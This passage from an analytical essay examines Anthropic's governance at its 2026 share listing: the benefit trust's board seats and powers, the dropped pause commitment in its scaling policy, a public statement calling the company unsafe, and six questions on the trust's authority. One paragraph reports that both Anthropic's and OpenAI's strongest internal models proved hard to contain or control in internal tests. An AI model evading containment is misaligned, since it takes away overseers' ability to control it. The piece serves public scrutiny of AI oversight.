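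Such vacancies are a problem because an evenly split board of six would leave the decision to the chief executive. Recruiting a director for a company worth more than a trillion dollars takes time and should not be rushed, but the trustees knew that a listing was coming, and Novo Nordisk's foundation had four new directors in place 24 days after its dispute became public. Five months without a majority suggests either that the trust found recruitment difficult or that it did not expect to need its majority soon.

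Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, make up the board's safety and risk committee. By loops's count of the seats, both were chosen by the trust rather than the founders. Narasimhan has also worked for many years in an industry where companies cannot sell a product until a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe.

### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic would have had to pause whether or not its rivals did. One longtime critic recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

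In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The argument for dropping them is that a careful developer that stops alone only lets less careful ones overtake it. Anthropic kept to this position in its October filing. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will slow development of the most advanced models only if the whole industry does.

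The argument has some force, but it could have been made just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. What had changed was the company's value, which *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* puts at about $4 billion in 2023 and investors put at $965 billion in May 2026. Google's promise to DeepMind and Musk's to xAI also failed once the technology had become valuable. Anthropic could change the policy by itself, just as xAI could change its benefit status.

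The policy required the board to consult the trust before approving changes, so the trustees could advise but not block them. They also could not have won a board vote through their directors, because at most three of those directors were on the board in February. The trust had only just gained the right to a fourth seat and did not fill it until April.

It is unclear what the trustees advised. If they agreed with the change, it is not evidence that they lacked power, because Dahl's test requires a disagreement. If they objected, they failed to stop it. In either case, the trust did not preserve the company's best-known safety promise, and no trustee is known to have criticised the decision. Publishing the trust's advice on policy changes would let outsiders see whether the trustees had agreed or objected.

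### The November statement and the staff's doubts

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. By their count, more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

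The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they presumably disagreed about what Anthropic ought to do. Their number is weak evidence of whether the trust works. The charge about self-improving AI is more relevant. Mowshowitz found in the October filing that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Trustees who wanted to stop this work would be opposing the strategy that Anthropic had just presented to investors.

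On 24 November Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models internal. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

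The report relies on insiders and does not establish how many employees share these doubts. But if many of Anthropic's employees think the strongest models are unsafe, they might prefer the trust's candidate in the employee vote. OpenAI's staff wanted their chief executive back in 2023, and observers have tended to assume that Anthropic's staff would also support their managers against the trust.

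Anthropic's reply also exposes a gap in the structure. If an internal model is dangerous, the dangerous decisions are about training and testing it, long before any release. The trust can influence those decisions only through its directors, who need to hear about them in time. The trustees' agreement with the company lets them request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but the company can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

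This right is broader than that of Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee and receives the same information as the company's directors. But trustees must know what to ask for, so they too would benefit from automatic reports of serious failures of control and from a way for worried employees to write to them directly.

### Two centres of power

Anthropic justifies the founders' share by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It has a stronger case for having both the share and the trust. Public shareholders might press for faster releases, but neither the founders nor the trust has to comply. The founders can protect the trust from investors, and the trust can outvote the founders if they come to care more about money than safety. Meta and SpaceX have no comparable body that can outvote their founders.

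The founders' protection is stronger than the trust's. The founders can always use their 50.1%, need only four people to agree, and run the company every day. The trustees have part-time posts, need four separate directors to agree, and may have to win an employee vote for one of those directors. The founders will get their way in an ordinary year because nobody tries to stop them, and they will also be better prepared for a crisis.

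The founders can choose to end their control ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网, and it ends anyway if too few of them remain. The board will then split into three groups of directors with three-year terms, making it harder for a new owner to replace the directors quickly. The trust would be the most powerful body left. But if Anthropic is right about how fast AI is advancing, the most important decisions may come before the founders' control ends.

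Critics also object to the secrecy around the trust. For more than three years after setting it up, Anthropic published only summaries of it. As late as October 2026, loops was still asking the company to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might have bound the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. The prospectus has since disclosed more about the trust than Anthropic had ever told the public. The trust exists for the public, but these details came out because securities law protects investors.

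### The six questions for the trust

1. Who selects the body? The trustees choose their successors after consulting the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and one of them is still the chair. No trustee is known to have joined over the managers' objections.

2. What does it know? The trustees can ask the company for information, with some exceptions. Two directors whom the trust apparently appointed make up the board's safety and risk committee. It is unclear whether serious incidents reach the trustees automatically.

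3. What can it do alone? It can elect and remove three directors, one short of a majority. For the fourth it may need the nominating committee's approval or the employees' votes. It cannot stop a release or a training run itself.

4. What does using its power cost? Replacing a director costs little. Anthropic could probably survive a delay of some months, thanks to the money it raised in November. Dismissing Dario Amodei could set off the kind of revolt that defeated OpenAI's directors.

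5. Who can take the power away? Reportedly 85% of ordinary shareholders, at least once the founders' control has ended. The trustees can also give up some of their powers by agreement, and they may already have done so.

6. Who outside will enforce it? The company itself can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Since the listing, shareholders with $2 million of stock can also sue over the directors' duty to balance profit with the public benefit. None of these plaintiffs has much reason to demand a costlier, slower or safer Anthropic, and no attorney general is known to have an agreement with the company like the ones that bind OpenAI.
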